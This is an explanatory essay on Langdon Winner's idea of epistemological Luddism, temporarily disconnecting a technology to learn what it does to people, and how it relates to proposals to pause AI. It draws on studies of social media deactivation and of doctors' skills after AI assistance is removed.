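# Epistemological Luddism and proposals to pause AI

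## What problem were Langdon Winner's remedies meant to solve?

Epistemological Luddism is a method of studying a technology by disconnecting it for a time and observing what happens to the people and institutions that relied on it. The American political theorist Langdon Winner proposed it at the end of *Autonomous Technology* (1977), and in later work he argued that ordinary citizens should deliberate over technological choices. Proposals to pause or ban the development of advanced AI have since revived the idea of a deliberate stop, mostly to protect against disaster. Disaster was not Winner's main worry, so how much the two kinds of stop have in common depends on what problem he meant to solve.

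Winner studied political theory at Berkeley during the protests of the 1960s. In his preface he traces the book to a speech of December 1964 in which the student activist Mario Savio urged a crowd to put their bodies on the gears of an odious machine and make it stop. By the machine, Savio meant the university and the order behind it. Winner's subject is about as broad, since by technology he means organisations and techniques as well as apparatus. The field he helped to found has since honoured him for this work, and Schraube (2021), in *Langdon Winner’s Theory of Technological Politics*, notes that he shared the 2020 Bernal Prize of the Society for Social Studies of Science with Sharon Traweek.

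The book's title refers to an old fear that technology has slipped out of human direction and now shapes human ends instead of serving them. Winner took the fear from its best-known exponents, above all the French writer Jacques Ellul. He thought much of it remained valid even without the idea that machines have wills of their own. People still operate the machines, but the usual account of a tool describes few of their dealings with large technical systems. In that account, a person wants something, picks a means, uses it and judges the result by the original want. Most people meet a large technical system at only one point, as customers or as working parts, and have no say in what it is for.

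### Drift, imperative, reverse adaptation, somnambulism

Winner calls the way such systems grow *drift*. Many separate innovations, each adopted for a narrow purpose, add up to a result that nobody chose. People bought cars to get about faster, for example, but nobody decided on the American city as a whole, which Winner sees as full of the unwanted results of successive rational plans. Nobody could have foreseen some of these results, but others, such as the rising noise of city streets, were easy to predict and limit, and people let them happen anyway. Winner's explanation is that industrial societies count on technology to do more than it was adopted for, so they leave the outcome open in the hope of unplanned benefits and put up with the unplanned harms. Ordinary interest-group politics handles drift badly because people cannot organise to defend an interest before they know it is threatened.

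Winner's best evidence for drift comes from the Skolt reindeer herders of the Sevettijärvi region in Finland, who took up the snowmobile in the 1960s and whom Pertti Pelto studied. The herders wanted faster herding and got it, with one mechanised roundup replacing a winter spent close to the animals. But the tame reindeer went wild, and the herds shrank, possibly because stampedes strained pregnant females. Machines and fuel cost cash, so poorer families sold their reindeer and gave up herding, and a highly egalitarian community very quickly became hierarchical. Pelto did not attribute all of this to the snowmobile, since differences between individual herders also mattered. The effects were unusually easy to see because the community was small, the change was quick and an observer was there. No such before-and-after comparison is possible in a city that has had cars for generations.

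Drift explains how people end up somewhere they did not choose, and the *technological imperative* explains why they stay there. It is the pressure to keep supplying whatever an existing technology needs to go on working. A car is useless without factories, repair shops, fuel and highways, so a society that has settled on cars must provide them all, including things it never foresaw and might have preferred to avoid. The pressure is moral as well as practical. Once daily life depends on electricity, anyone who opposes the next power station looks malicious or mad. Other writers, including Erich Fromm, use the phrase for the belief that people ought to do whatever is technically possible, which Winner suggests calling "technomania" instead. The distinction is useful in any discussion of halts because technomania leads people to pursue new technologies, while the imperative makes it hard to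 give up those they have already built.

People also come to want what the system can supply. In *reverse adaptation*, people adjust their ends to fit the technical means available. For example, the wish to move about becomes the wish to own a car, which leads people to support the roads and refineries that cars require. Winner finds the same reversal in large organisations. After putting men on the moon, NASA proposed one new mission after another to justify keeping its team together. Power companies spent millions advertising appliances that use a lot of electricity while warning of an energy crisis. The same reversal occurs when firms control their own markets or capture the agencies that regulate them.

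Winner himself calls reverse adaptation a hypothesis. He suggests testing it by working out how much of the US federal budget or of consumer spending fits the pattern and how much fits the ordinary account of tools serving purposes, but says that running the test is not his present aim. Instead he offers a series of telling cases. An economist could explain most of them as firms and agencies acting in their own interest, and Winner doesn't deny that economic forces are at work; he doubts only that they decide everything. The claim that ends are sometimes adjusted to fit means seems safe, but he would need more evidence to show that this becomes the normal way of settling what large systems do.

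The last of the four terms is *technological somnambulism*, Winner's name for accepting large technological changes without noticing or debating them. In *The Whale and the Reactor*, Winner (1986) illustrates it with two neighbours, one walking and the other driving. The driver honks and tries to invite his friend to dinner, but neither can hear the other over the traffic, and the driver has to move on when a car behind him honks. Walking came to look odd in cities laid out for drivers without any public body deciding that it should, and a walker can even become a suspect. Winner mentions a man whom the San Diego police repeatedly arrested for his late-night walks, until the US Supreme Court took his side.

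Winner prefers the term "sleepwalking" to "determinism" because it leaves room for choice. He thinks people sleepwalk because they equate new machinery with progress and leave the question of how things work to engineers. He also calls technology a licence to forget, since much of the appeal of any device is that its owner can stop thinking about it.

### Technology as legislation

This leads to the claim that underlies Winner's politics, that technology is a kind of legislation. A law determines what people may and must do, and on what terms they deal with one another. To a large extent, a road network does the same. It determines how far people live from work, who can reach a shop without help and who can use the street, and it binds people who never agreed to it. But it has no legislature. Winner compares modern societies to the American founders, had they slept through the constitutional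 convention of 1787 and woken up under a constitution.

Technologies resemble laws more in their effects than in their origins. A statute has authors whom voters can blame, but Winner's account of drift implies that a technical order often has none. He also draws a hopeful conclusion from the comparison. If different ideas of social life call for different technologies, then a democratic people could choose technologies that suit the social life it wants.

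It also lets him divide the critics of technology into two camps. One camp, which he calls utilitarian-pluralist, sees technology as the cause of certain bad effects. Its members try to predict those effects, estimate their costs, and find political ways to share the costs and risks fairly. They ask, for example, how much people will pay for a car that does not pollute, or whether an airport in the middle of town is worth the noise. Consumer protection belongs here, as do most environmental law and technology assessment, the organised study of a technology's likely social effects. Winner grants that nearly all the influential work of his day was of this sort and that it had already shaped major laws.

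The other camp holds that technology causes trouble chiefly by becoming part of the fabric of life. On this view, the important changes are the new arrangements of everyday activity, which are present as soon as people live by them, rather than later consequences that a regulator might intercept. Winner summarizes the difference by saying that for the utilitarian-pluralists technology *requires* legislation, while for their rivals it *is* legislation.

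If cars were silent and clean, never crashed, and had their remaining burdens shared fairly, the utilitarian-pluralist would have little left to object to, but a critic who starts from the fabric of life would keep nearly all of their complaint. That critic objects to the distances, the streets without walkers, and the way the wish to move about has become a wish to own a vehicle. Winner says much the same about technology in general. He argues that if invention stopped tomorrow and no further side effects appeared, the questions about technology's place in human life would remain.

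A defender of cost-and-risk analysis could answer that it should also count harms such as loneliness and dependence. Winner acknowledges that some environmental and sociological studies already gave weight to things without a price. But he argues that measurement changes what people value. American schools drilled pupils for multiple-choice entrance examinations that did not test writing, until there was real concern that basic writing skills were declining. He also argues that assessment comes too late, because assessors tend to treat the technology as settled and study its "impacts". He likens this to measuring the tread marks after the bulldozer has rolled over us. Loeb, in *Does Facebook Have Politics?*, a review of the 2020 edition of *The Whale and the Reactor*, notes a related suspicion of the word "risk", that once people agree to weigh dangers against benefits, they generally find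 the benefits worth having.

Neither argument shows that cost-and-risk analysis must fail, since assessors could start earlier and count more effects. Winner's better point is about which question comes first. He argues that whether a society uses a technology at all matters far more than how it uses it, and rules about side effects take the use for granted. Halting a technology need not take its use for granted, but it can. A regulator who takes a car off the road until its maker repairs the brakes is still working within the cost-and-risk view. A halt fits Winner's view only if it reopens the question of what part the car plays in people's lives.

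The second camp had little to offer on that question in 1977. Winner could find no name for the camp and called it disjointed and feeble. Its members were founding free schools, communes and self-managed workplaces, but he thought none of them had a body of knowledge about how to live with different technologies, or even a clear view of what the existing ones did. His remedies were meant to address that ignorance. Unplugging a system would show people what they had come to depend on, and public deliberation would give them a chance to decide whether they wanted it.

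### The Luddites

The original Luddites were textile workers in the English Midlands and North who, from 1811, petitioned, protested and broke machines in the name of a mythical leader, Ned Ludd, according to the National Archives' *Record revealed*. In Winner's account, they asked whether a new machine improved the product and whether it improved the work, and if either answer was no, they held that nobody should be allowed to introduce it. He credits this formulation to Larry Spence, so it is best read as a modern interpretation of what the Luddites wanted. Historians describe something closer to a labour dispute. Hobsbawm (1952), in *The machine breakers*, argues that the Midlands Luddites had no special hostility to machines and wrecked both old and new ones to force concessions on wages and other matters. He calls this "collective bargaining by riot", and it made sense in a trade scattered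 over many villages, where an ordinary strike was hard to enforce. Griffin, in *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots*, likewise finds that machine-breakers of the period mostly objected to what machinery did to labour and social relations, and seldom to innovation itself. There is some support for the question about the product. In March 1811 the knitters demanded better pay and an end to "cut-ups", cheap stockings sewn from pieces of wider cloth, according to Knitting Together's *Luddite frame breaking*, which estimates that they had destroyed over eight hundred knitting frames by some point in 1812. Roberts, in *Rural Luddism and the makeshift economy of the Nottinghamshire framework knitters*, judges the Nottinghamshire movement to have been a good deal less moderate than earlier accounts suggested.

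### Some terms from AI

In proposals to pause AI, a *frontier model* is an AI model among the most capable of its time, so the label moves to new models as they overtake older ones. *Training* is the long computation that produces a model. Software adjusts an enormous number of internal values until the model does well on its data and tasks. *Deployment* means making the trained model available to users. Halting training leaves every deployed model running, so it doesn't take away something people may already rely on, as withdrawing a deployed model would.

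Developers also use AI to do AI research. Models write code, run experiments and help to build their successors. A company can do this with a model it has never released, so the model may speed up the next round of training before anyone outside the company can use it or object to it.

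## What is epistemological Luddism?

Winner comes to epistemological Luddism only in the last ten pages of *Autonomous Technology*, after a list of remedies that he only half believes in. Readers expect a book like his to end with recommendations, so he first gives the ones they could probably predict. Society should look for new kinds of technology that avoid the troubles of the present ones. The people who will use a technology, or live with its effects, should take a direct part in planning, building and controlling it. He adds three maxims for designers. Non-experts should be able to understand any system likely to affect them. Builders should keep a system flexible, so that it does not permanently set the pattern of people's lives. People should judge a technology worse the more dependent it makes them, because those who cannot live without a system they neither understand nor control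 are not free to change it. He also wants people to recover a sense of which means are fitting, and with it the ability to turn down a technology even when it has some narrow use.

Winner says he is convinced that measures like these point to a new beginning, but he soon adds that they sound utopian, for two reasons. One is that existing technologies already take up the space, resources and habits that any rival would need. Most reformers propose only to add a better system to the existing ones, which leaves the old problems in place. His example is the counterculture of the late 1960s, which changed clothes, music and drugs, and had managers wearing bell-bottoms, but left the networks of daily life intact.

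The other reason is that nobody knows how to build technology differently or has a method for finding out. The historian Lewis Mumford suggested going back to small-scale craftsmanship, but Winner answers that the world that gave that tradition its meaning has vanished.

Winner starts from a remark by Glenn Seaborg, the chemist who had chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission. Seaborg had written that technology is no juggernaut, since people made it and can tear it down or modify it at will. Winner calls this almost pure fantasy, because in practice people keep adding to their technologies, discard a few obsolete parts, and hardly ever think of dismantling a system that works. But he still takes up Seaborg's idea, reasoning that technical work consists largely of taking things apart and putting them together, so people could take apart a troublesome system to find out what it does to them.

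### The method and its limits

In epistemological Luddism, people would pick a technology they consider problematic and disconnect it for a time. They could then use what they learned to invent something that better serves goals they have thought through. The word "epistemological" refers to the aim of gaining knowledge. Winner proposes the procedure as a method of inquiry and says explicitly that it is not a solution.

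People can disconnect things other than machines, and Winner thinks the physical apparatus is usually the least interesting part. For example, a school could suspend its timetable and leave all its equipment in place.

He wants observers to look at how people depend on a particular device and what routines they have built around it, how rationalised techniques affect the way people deal with one another, and how large networks shape everyday life. With the telephone, observers would note who reaches for it and when, whether friends who used to ring now visit, and how much of the day people had planned on the assumption that anyone can reach anyone.

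Winner expects readers to mistake this for a call to smash machines, so he sets limits. The disconnection is temporary, and it must not involve destroying machines or endangering life or safety. The 1977 text doesn't say how long the experiment should last or give a *lifting condition*, a statement of what must be true before a halt ends. Presumably people reconnect the system once they have learned enough, but he leaves them to judge when that is.

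These limits make Winner's method narrower than some later descriptions of it. Matt Tierney's *Dismantlings*, which Loeb reviews in *General Ludd in the Long Seventies*, treats the Luddism of the 1970s as "a gradual relinquishing of machines" whose continued use would offend ethical principles, and counts Winner's idea as an example. But anyone who gives up a machine on principle has already judged it, whereas Winner wants people to disconnect first and judge afterwards.

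Winner was hardly neutral about the verdict, though. Bennett (2021), in *Technopolitics in a Twilight Civilization*, finds an early form of the proposal in a 1972 essay in which Winner quoted a lyric by the rock musician Don Van Vliet to the effect that more is really less. An investigator who starts from that suspicion ought to decide beforehand what result would show that a system is worth having. Winner does not do this, although he allows that people may decide to restore what they disconnected.

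### Three ways to disconnect

The mildest version is a *withdrawal experiment* in the plain sense, in which a group or a single person arranges in advance to do without a technology they use, such as the car, the television or the telephone, for a while and carefully records the effects. Winner expects participants to suffer something like an addict's withdrawal, and the needs, habits and discomforts that emerge are the data. From these they work out what their relationship to the device has been, then decide whether to resume using it and on what terms. Winner calls this an altogether rare opportunity. Most people have never decided what place the telephone should have in their lives, because it had one before they thought about it.

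Winner also proposes a version for reformers. Before designing changes to a factory, school, business or public agency, they could disconnect crucial links in it and study the results. He admits that the most likely result is some kind of chaos, but he prefers that to the hidden confusion on which he thinks many important institutions already run. While the links are disconnected, the reformers can ask what the institution is for, whether its technology serves that purpose, and whether they can think of anything better than reconnecting everything as it was. An office that suspended its internal memos for two weeks might discover that many of them only dealt with other memos, or that staff couldn't find contracts without them.

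Disconnecting an institution raises a problem of consent. People who give up their own telephones are volunteers, but reformers who disconnect part of a school also make that choice for its pupils and teachers. Winner complained that technology binds people who never agreed to it, and the same complaint would apply to a disconnection ordered from above. He mentions advance agreement only for giving up a device, and he does not say who would have the authority to unplug an institution.

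The version Winner considers by far the most significant requires no direct action. Society would decline to repair technological systems as they break down. He argues that many of society's biggest investments merely prop up failing technologies, and that people then count the expense as growth. He mentions freeways, suburban developments and centralised systems of water, power, sewers and police. If people let such systems fail, they could begin a serious search for entirely new ways of living.

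Letting a system die directly challenges the technological imperative, since repair is much of what an existing technology needs to keep working. But this version fits his own method worst. Nobody chooses when the system fails, and nobody reconnects it afterwards, so observers cannot compare life with it, without it and with it again. It is also not really an inquiry, because whoever lets a system die has decided against it, or at least against paying for it, before the study begins.

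### Does the argument hold?

Winner does not set out his reasoning step by step, but it comes to roughly this:

1. To build a better technological order, people need to know what their present technologies do for them and to them.
2. They lack this knowledge, because they cannot see how far they depend on a system while it is running.
3. Disconnecting the system for a time brings the dependence into view.
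4. Nothing less drastic would do so.
5. People can disconnect at least some important systems without endangering anyone.
6. So in certain cases they should.

Reformers need this knowledge, but it is not enough. A town that did without cars for a month would learn which journeys people cannot give up, which would help a planner, but not how to lay out its streets, run its buses or pay for either. Winner worried that nobody knows how to build differently. Unplugging the old system shows people what a new one would have to do, but they mostly learn how to build by building.

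People know that they depend on a system while it is running, but they have a poor idea of how much and for what. Everyone knows that a city without electricity would be in trouble, and the engineers who run the grid can probably say which pumps and hospitals would be in trouble first. Winner listed what the car requires, from fuel to highways, without taking anyone's car away, and Pelto learned what the snowmobile did to the Skolt herders by studying its arrival. But people cannot easily see, while a system is working, which uses they would replace within days if it stopped, which they would go on missing, and which they would find they had never much wanted. Records of use do not settle this, because a person who drives every day might easily take the train, while one who drives twice a year might have no other way to get there.

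Disconnection would supply some of the missing knowledge, but less clearly than Winner suggests, as his comparison with addiction shows. A heavy coffee drinker who stops may have headaches for several days. The headaches are evidence of the habit, but little evidence of whether the drinker is better off with coffee. Similarly, people may be miserable in their first week without a telephone mostly because they lost it suddenly, and a short experiment can end before anyone has adapted.

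The opposite error is just as likely, because participants know that the experiment will end. They can put off an awkward journey or a long call until it is over, so a month without a car looks easier than a life without one. The critic Casey Cep made a related point in *The New Yorker* about people who take days off from their phones and computers. The Rumpus' *Wired in for Life* (2014) quotes Cep as writing that few of them want to give up their citizenship in the land of technology, and that they only travel outside it on "temporary visas".

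What a person learns by disconnecting also depends on who else disconnects. Someone who gives up the telephone in a city full of telephones learns what it is like to be left out. That is worth knowing, but the same person would learn something different if the whole city gave up telephones, because everyone would have to make other arrangements. Winner speaks of both individuals and groups, but large groups would have to disconnect to show what he is interested in, which is how large networks affect everyday life.

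The claim that nothing less drastic would work is the weakest of the set. An obvious alternative is to survey thousands of people about what they would miss if they gave up a technology, or how much money they would want for giving it up. Nobody would have to go without anything. The answers would be forecasts from people who may never have lived without the technology, and if Winner is right that people sleepwalk through technological change, surveys will also miss whatever respondents have never noticed. These are good reasons to check surveys against a few actual withdrawals, but not to abandon them.

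Accident reports have different strengths from planned withdrawals. A power failure disconnects everybody at once, whether they volunteered or not, and the damage is already done, so studying it requires only an investigation. Winner accepts that people can learn from accidents. In an interview in the German yearbook *Autonomie und Unheimlichkeit* (Friedrich, Gehring and colleagues, 2020), he compares two blackouts in New York. Press reports of the 1965 blackout described people helping each other, whereas the 1977 blackout brought looting and violence. He concludes that drawing lessons from breakdowns is tricky. Anyone who had studied only one of the two would have been wrong about how people behave in a blackout. A single planned withdrawal has the same weakness, so whoever runs one should repeat it in other places before saying much about the technology itself.

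Surveys and accident reports could therefore provide much of the data, and it makes sense to start with them because they cost less. But neither ends in a decision about the technology. Survey respondents only answer questions, and the victims of a blackout want the power back. The participants in Winner's experiment agree to give up a technology, experience its absence, and are then supposed to decide together what place it should have. If he is right that people never properly chose their technologies, that decision may be worth more than the data.

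The remaining issue is safety, since Winner rules out any act that would endanger people. Giving up television endangers nobody. Giving up the telephone might, if someone in the house has a heart attack, but a group can keep one for emergencies. Declining to repair is much harder to reconcile with Winner's promise. His own list of propped-up systems includes water supply and sewers, and a city that let these fail would have disease long before it had new forms of social life. A defender could reply that leaving a pipe alone is not an act, but a city that adopts neglect as a policy is still choosing to endanger the people who drink the water.

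To stay within the limit, the city would have to pick systems people can do without, such as a freeway with other roads nearby, and close them before they became dangerous. It would have to inspect the structure, set a closing date and put up barriers. These steps are direct action after all, so the city might as well plan to record what happens.

### A week or a month

Bennett calls epistemological Luddism a radical proposal, and Winner himself spoke of somewhat drastic steps in 1977. He is much milder in the interview with Friedrich and colleagues' yearbook, where he calls the suggestion impish and its steps tiny and modest. He imagines telling a "big shot" with a plan for rebuilding technological society that the plan is excellent, but that the two of them should start with a smaller test. They would do without one crucial part of the system for a week or a month and see what problems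 and possibilities arise.

The purpose here differs slightly from 1977, when Winner wanted knowledge for the design of new technologies. The experiment is now mainly a test of the person with the plan, since someone who cannot manage a week without one device may want to reconsider replacing all of them. Winner includes himself and other philosophers of technology among those to be tested. He does not repeat the advice to let failing systems die, but he expects the climate emergency to force a long series of such experiences on people anyway.

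He had already tried the experiment on his students. Over the years he asked several classes to choose a technology they relied on every day, do without it for one week, write down what happened and discuss the results. He also asked them not to do anything that would affect their safety or wellbeing. Among other things, they gave up mechanical transport, clock time, prepared food, artificial light and synthetic fabrics. Most failed to finish. *Students Attempt to Give Up Technology for a Week and Mostly Fail* (Schaffhauser, 2008) reports that in a stricter exercise at the University of Central Florida, only two of 26 students managed five days without phones, computers, television and similar devices.

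According to Winner, the students who failed came to recognise that they were utterly dependent on what they had chosen to give up. Some may have failed for more ordinary reasons, since their other courses continued as usual and dropping the exercise probably had few consequences. Some of the choices were also nearly impossible for one person alone. A student who gives up clock time, for example, still has to get to lectures on time.

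The failures also cut the method short. Someone who gives in early has felt the discomfort but has not lived without the technology long enough to say whether they want it back, or in what form. Winner used the failures in his teaching instead. Many of the students were engineers, and he could ask them in class how intelligible, controllable, adaptable or addictive their own devices would be for their users. Apart from addiction, an extreme case of dependency, these are nearly the same as the maxims he had listed and doubted in 1977. The students now had some personal experience of why a designer might care about them.

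### A jolt to perception

The exercise may never have been mainly about collecting data, since it teaches students even when they fail to complete it. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann, who conducted the interview, understands Winner in roughly this way. *Epistemological Luddism* (Nordmann 2021) begins with the observation that people argue over whether to accept, regulate or ban emerging technologies but take cars, power plants, packaged meat and antibiotics as given. On this view, technology limits people's freedom most by already being there. Something has to interrupt their acceptance of the world they were born into before they can view it critically, and for Nordmann the luddite experience is that interruption.

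He compares it to what the critic Walter Benjamin called a dialectical image. Such an image combines two worlds that cannot form a coherent picture, so the viewer notices the cracks. Benjamin saw the technique in Soviet film editing, Bertolt Brecht's theatre, and Dadaist and Surrealist collage. Nordmann sees it in the whale and the reactor that Winner saw side by side on the Californian coast, and in Winner's walker and driver who cannot hold a conversation in traffic. He also sees it in *Koyaanisqatsi* (1983), a film Winner consulted on. The film shows modern life speeded up, with fast cuts, and ends with a slow-motion shot of a burning fragment of an exploded rocket falling to earth.

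On this reading, epistemological Luddism doesn't strictly require unplugging anything, since a film or a thought experiment can serve the same purpose without endangering anyone's water supply. Nordmann also doesn't think Winner is asking for fewer machines. The path forward most likely involves more and better ones.

Nordmann's account fits the interview and the classroom exercise well, but it fits the 1977 text less well, because Winner asked there for a meticulous process and told observers to treat withdrawal symptoms as prime data. An image may convince viewers that a city need not have grown up around the car, but it doesn't show them which journeys they would miss without cars. The jolt can also wear off, and Nordmann gives no evidence of how long it lasts or whether people choose differently afterwards, which a reformer would want to know.

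### Detoxes, highways and school tests

In 1977 Winner believed that there had never been any epistemological Luddites, except perhaps the social critic Paul Goodman on occasion. In *Epistemological Luddism*, Lachney and Dotson (2018) describe many people who do something similar. Schoolchildren and overworked professionals take digital "detoxes", a number of cities have dismantled urban highways, and a growing movement of American parents refuses to let their children sit state standardised tests. Lachney and Dotson find that these cases resemble nineteenth-century English Luddism and Winner's concept to different degrees. They also criticise scholars of science and technology for mostly studying how people create technologies and neglecting how people dismantle them.

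None of these examples is a complete case by the standard of the 1977 text. A detox is temporary and voluntary, as Winner wanted, but it often involves one person at a time, and that person learns from it only by reflecting on it. Removing a highway changes daily life for everyone nearby, so it could reveal things that no individual could find out alone, but the city has normally already decided against the road and has no plan to put it back. Test refusal belongs here because a test, though not a machine, is a technique in Winner's broad sense, and he had criticised such examinations himself. But the parents are closer to the original Luddites, since they withhold cooperation from an arrangement they object to, and anything they learn about it is a by-product.

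The digital detox is the most promising case for learning, and the legal scholar Brett Frischmann has looked more closely at who can take one. Frischmann (2018) reports in *There's Nothing Wrong with Being a Luddite* that Lachney and Dotson think people who get through the withdrawal begin to recognise how strongly digital technology patterns their everyday lives. Frischmann agrees, and wants people to evaluate their lives both with and without the technologies they use. But he objects that the whole discussion assumes people are free in practice to disconnect, when many are not. Someone who leaves Facebook may lose touch with relatives and hear about events too late, and someone who leaves messages unanswered will soon annoy a boss or a spouse. Lachney and Dotson partly concede this when they write that individuals rarely have any substantive say over which technologies shape their lives.

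Frischmann answers that societies must build the freedom to be off into their surroundings, for instance by getting rid of addictive design and deliberately adding friction to some dealings with computers. He criticizes apps that warn people about overusing their phones, because people who rely on those apps are still relying on the phone. Winner wanted people to disconnect a technology in order to learn how to change it, but if Frischmann is right, many of them could not disconnect it until somebody had changed it a little. This would also distort the results of any experiment that relied on volunteers, since the people free to take part would tend to be those who depended on the technology least.

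## What is learned when a technology is taken away?

Winner wanted observers to record what happens when people do without a technology. Economists, doctors and computer scientists have since done this with far larger groups than his university classes. Their results support part of his argument, because people who go without a technology often learn things they had not predicted. But it's often unclear whether they have learned how useful the technology is or how dependent on it they have become.

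### Leaving alone and leaving together

Winner spoke of disconnecting for a week or a month, and a trial with Facebook users came close to that. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) recruited about 2,700 Americans before the 2018 midterm elections and asked how much they would want to be paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. About 61 percent named less than $102. The researchers paid a randomly chosen group of these people to deactivate and used the rest as a comparison group.

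The people who left Facebook gained about an hour a day. They spent more time with family and friends, and more time watching television alone. They knew less about the news, held less polarised political views and reported slightly higher wellbeing. Several weeks after they were free to return, they were still using the app about a fifth less than the comparison group. They also wanted less money to give it up again.

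The lower price is evidence for Winner's claim that only disconnection would show people what a technology means to them. People who had just spent four weeks without Facebook valued it less than people who had not, so a survey of people still using it would have overstated its value. But they may have wanted it less because they had lost the habit of checking it, without having learned anything about it.

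The trial also left out the 39 percent who had asked for the most money, whose dependence an investigator would most like to understand.

Everyone who left Facebook in this trial had friends who were still using it. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that measured the difference this makes in dollars, with more than 1,000 American college students. TikTok users wanted $55 on average to give up the app for four weeks while everyone else carried on, and $39 if the researchers were also asking the other participants at their university to leave. When the researchers offered to deactivate the accounts of all participants on the campus, including the student answering, the average user was willing to *pay* $24 for it. Instagram users wanted $47 to leave alone and $37 if others were also being asked, and would pay $6 for everyone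 to leave. The students had a reason to answer truthfully, because the researchers would later draw a sum at random and make a real offer to those whose answers implied that they would accept it.

Together, the $55 and the $24 imply that four weeks off TikTok alone are $79 worse for the average user than four weeks off it with everyone else. A student who leaves alone bears that whole loss and could easily mistake it for the value of the app. Among users who wished TikTok didn't exist but stayed on it, the most common reason was fear of missing out. Not every app works like this. Some 57 percent of all the students would prefer a world without TikTok, but only 5 percent would prefer one without Maps, which the researchers included because it has no social side.

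The students were mostly putting a price on a campus without TikTok, which they had never known, and the Facebook trial suggests that such prices can change with experience. But a change of sign is hard to explain by poor guessing alone, and it means that individual and collective detoxes can produce opposite valuations of the same product. Winner's classroom exercise, in which students gave up things that everyone around them kept, would have made some technologies look more valuable than they were to the group. It could also have made others look less valuable, since a student who gives up mechanical transport can still eat food that came by lorry.

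### Usefulness and dependence

People who struggle without a technology may have become dependent on it, or they may just have lost something useful. Measuring their performance at three points helps to distinguish the two: before they adopt the technology (p0), while they use it (p1), and after it is taken away (p2). The *withdrawal loss*, p1 minus p2, is how much their performance drops when they lose the technology. The *dependence created*, p0 minus p2, is how much worse they perform after losing it than they did before adopting it.

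Suppose a translator manages 50 pages a week before adopting translation software, 80 with it and 40 after losing it. The withdrawal loss is 40 pages, of which 10 are dependence created and 30 are the lost benefit of the software. If the translator had returned to 50 pages, the withdrawal loss would have been 30, with no dependence created. If using the software had taught the translator enough to manage 55 pages without it, the dependence created would be minus 5.

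The withdrawal loss is always the gain from adoption (p1 minus p0) plus the dependence created (p0 minus p2), so the loss alone doesn't show how much of it is dependence. Withdrawal symptoms mostly follow the loss, which is a problem for Winner, who told observers to treat them as prime data. To measure dependence, an observer also needs p0, which someone has to record before the technology arrives, and it is generations too late to do that for cars and telephones.

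Doctors who perform colonoscopies did have such records when AI arrived. They inspect the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Hospitals judge them partly by their *detection rate*, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. The AI marks suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 19 very experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. The date determined whether the system was on, so the doctors still did some examinations without it.

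In the three months before they began using the AI, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found them in 25.3 percent of 734 examinations with the AI on and 22.4 percent of 648 with it off. The withdrawal loss was therefore 2.9 percentage points (25.3 minus 22.4), and the dependence created was 6.0 points (28.4 minus 22.4), about a fifth of the original rate.

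Oddly, the dependence is larger than the loss. This can only happen when p1 is lower than p0, and the doctors did find adenomas less often with the AI than before they got it. Perhaps they relied on the software so much that they looked less carefully even when it was running, or perhaps the patients had changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more people from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Patients examined without AI in the later period were slightly younger, which makes adenomas less likely, but more of them were men, which makes adenomas more likely.

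Budzyń and colleagues found a clear drop in adenoma detection after adjusting for age and sex. But they could adjust only for what the centres had recorded, and the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of the patients. The two centres with the highest detection rates at the start also had the largest falls, as expected if those rates were partly luck. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination hardly changed. The withdrawal loss is less open to these doubts because it compares figures from the same months, but with so few examinations a gap of 2.9 points could easily be chance.

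In a Norwegian trial, the AI was removed altogether. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies performed before they had the AI, while they used it and after it was removed. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of five millimetres or more. Polyps include adenomas and other growths, so the Norwegian rates are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

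| | p0 | p1 | p2 | Withdrawal loss | Dependence created |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translator (invented), pages a week | 50 | 80 | 40 | 40 | 10 |
| Budzyń and colleagues, experienced doctors, % | 28.4 | 25.3 | 22.4 | 2.9 | 6.0 |
| Pedersen and colleagues, experienced doctors, % | 28.3 | 26.7 | 27.2 | −0.5 | 1.1 |
| Pedersen and colleagues, less experienced doctors, % | 31.9 | 39.5 | 36.3 | 3.2 | −4.4 |

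The less experienced Norwegian doctors clearly did better while they had the AI. Neither group's rate after the removal differed significantly from its rate before adoption. The minus 4.4, which would suggest learning, shrank almost to zero when the researchers adjusted for which doctor did each examination. These doctors were also still gaining practice during the roughly 17 months between the two phases, and three of the seven did 25 examinations or fewer after losing the AI.

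Pedersen and colleagues suggest that their result differs from the Polish one because the Polish doctors were still using the AI on other days. If that's right, the deskilling is temporary, and a doctor who uses AI every other day might do worse unaided than one who has given it up. The two studies differ in too many other ways to settle this. There is little other evidence from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. Learning with AI from the start may even improve doctors' independent work, as Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, though they studied only six endoscopists. So far, studies of colonoscopy after AI is taken away have found a possible short-term dependence but no lasting one.

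### Learners

In the model, people who never adopt the technology stay at p0. That is a reasonable assumption over six months for a doctor with decades of experience, but not for pupils, who are supposed to improve. A pupil may do better after losing a tool than before getting it and still have learned less than classmates who never had it. For learners, the p0 in the formula should therefore be replaced with the score of a similar group that never used the technology, measured at the same time as p2.

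*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial that included a comparison group without AI. According to PsyPost, it took place in autumn 2023 at a large high school in Turkey, with nearly 1,000 pupils and four 90-minute mathematics sessions. Some pupils practised with a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4, some with a version that gave hints but not answers, and some without AI. All of them then took a test without AI. KQED reports that pupils with the ordinary chatbot solved 48 percent more practice problems than those without AI but scored 17 percent worse on the test. Pupils with the hint-giving version solved 127 percent more practice problems and did about as well on the test as those who had practised without AI.

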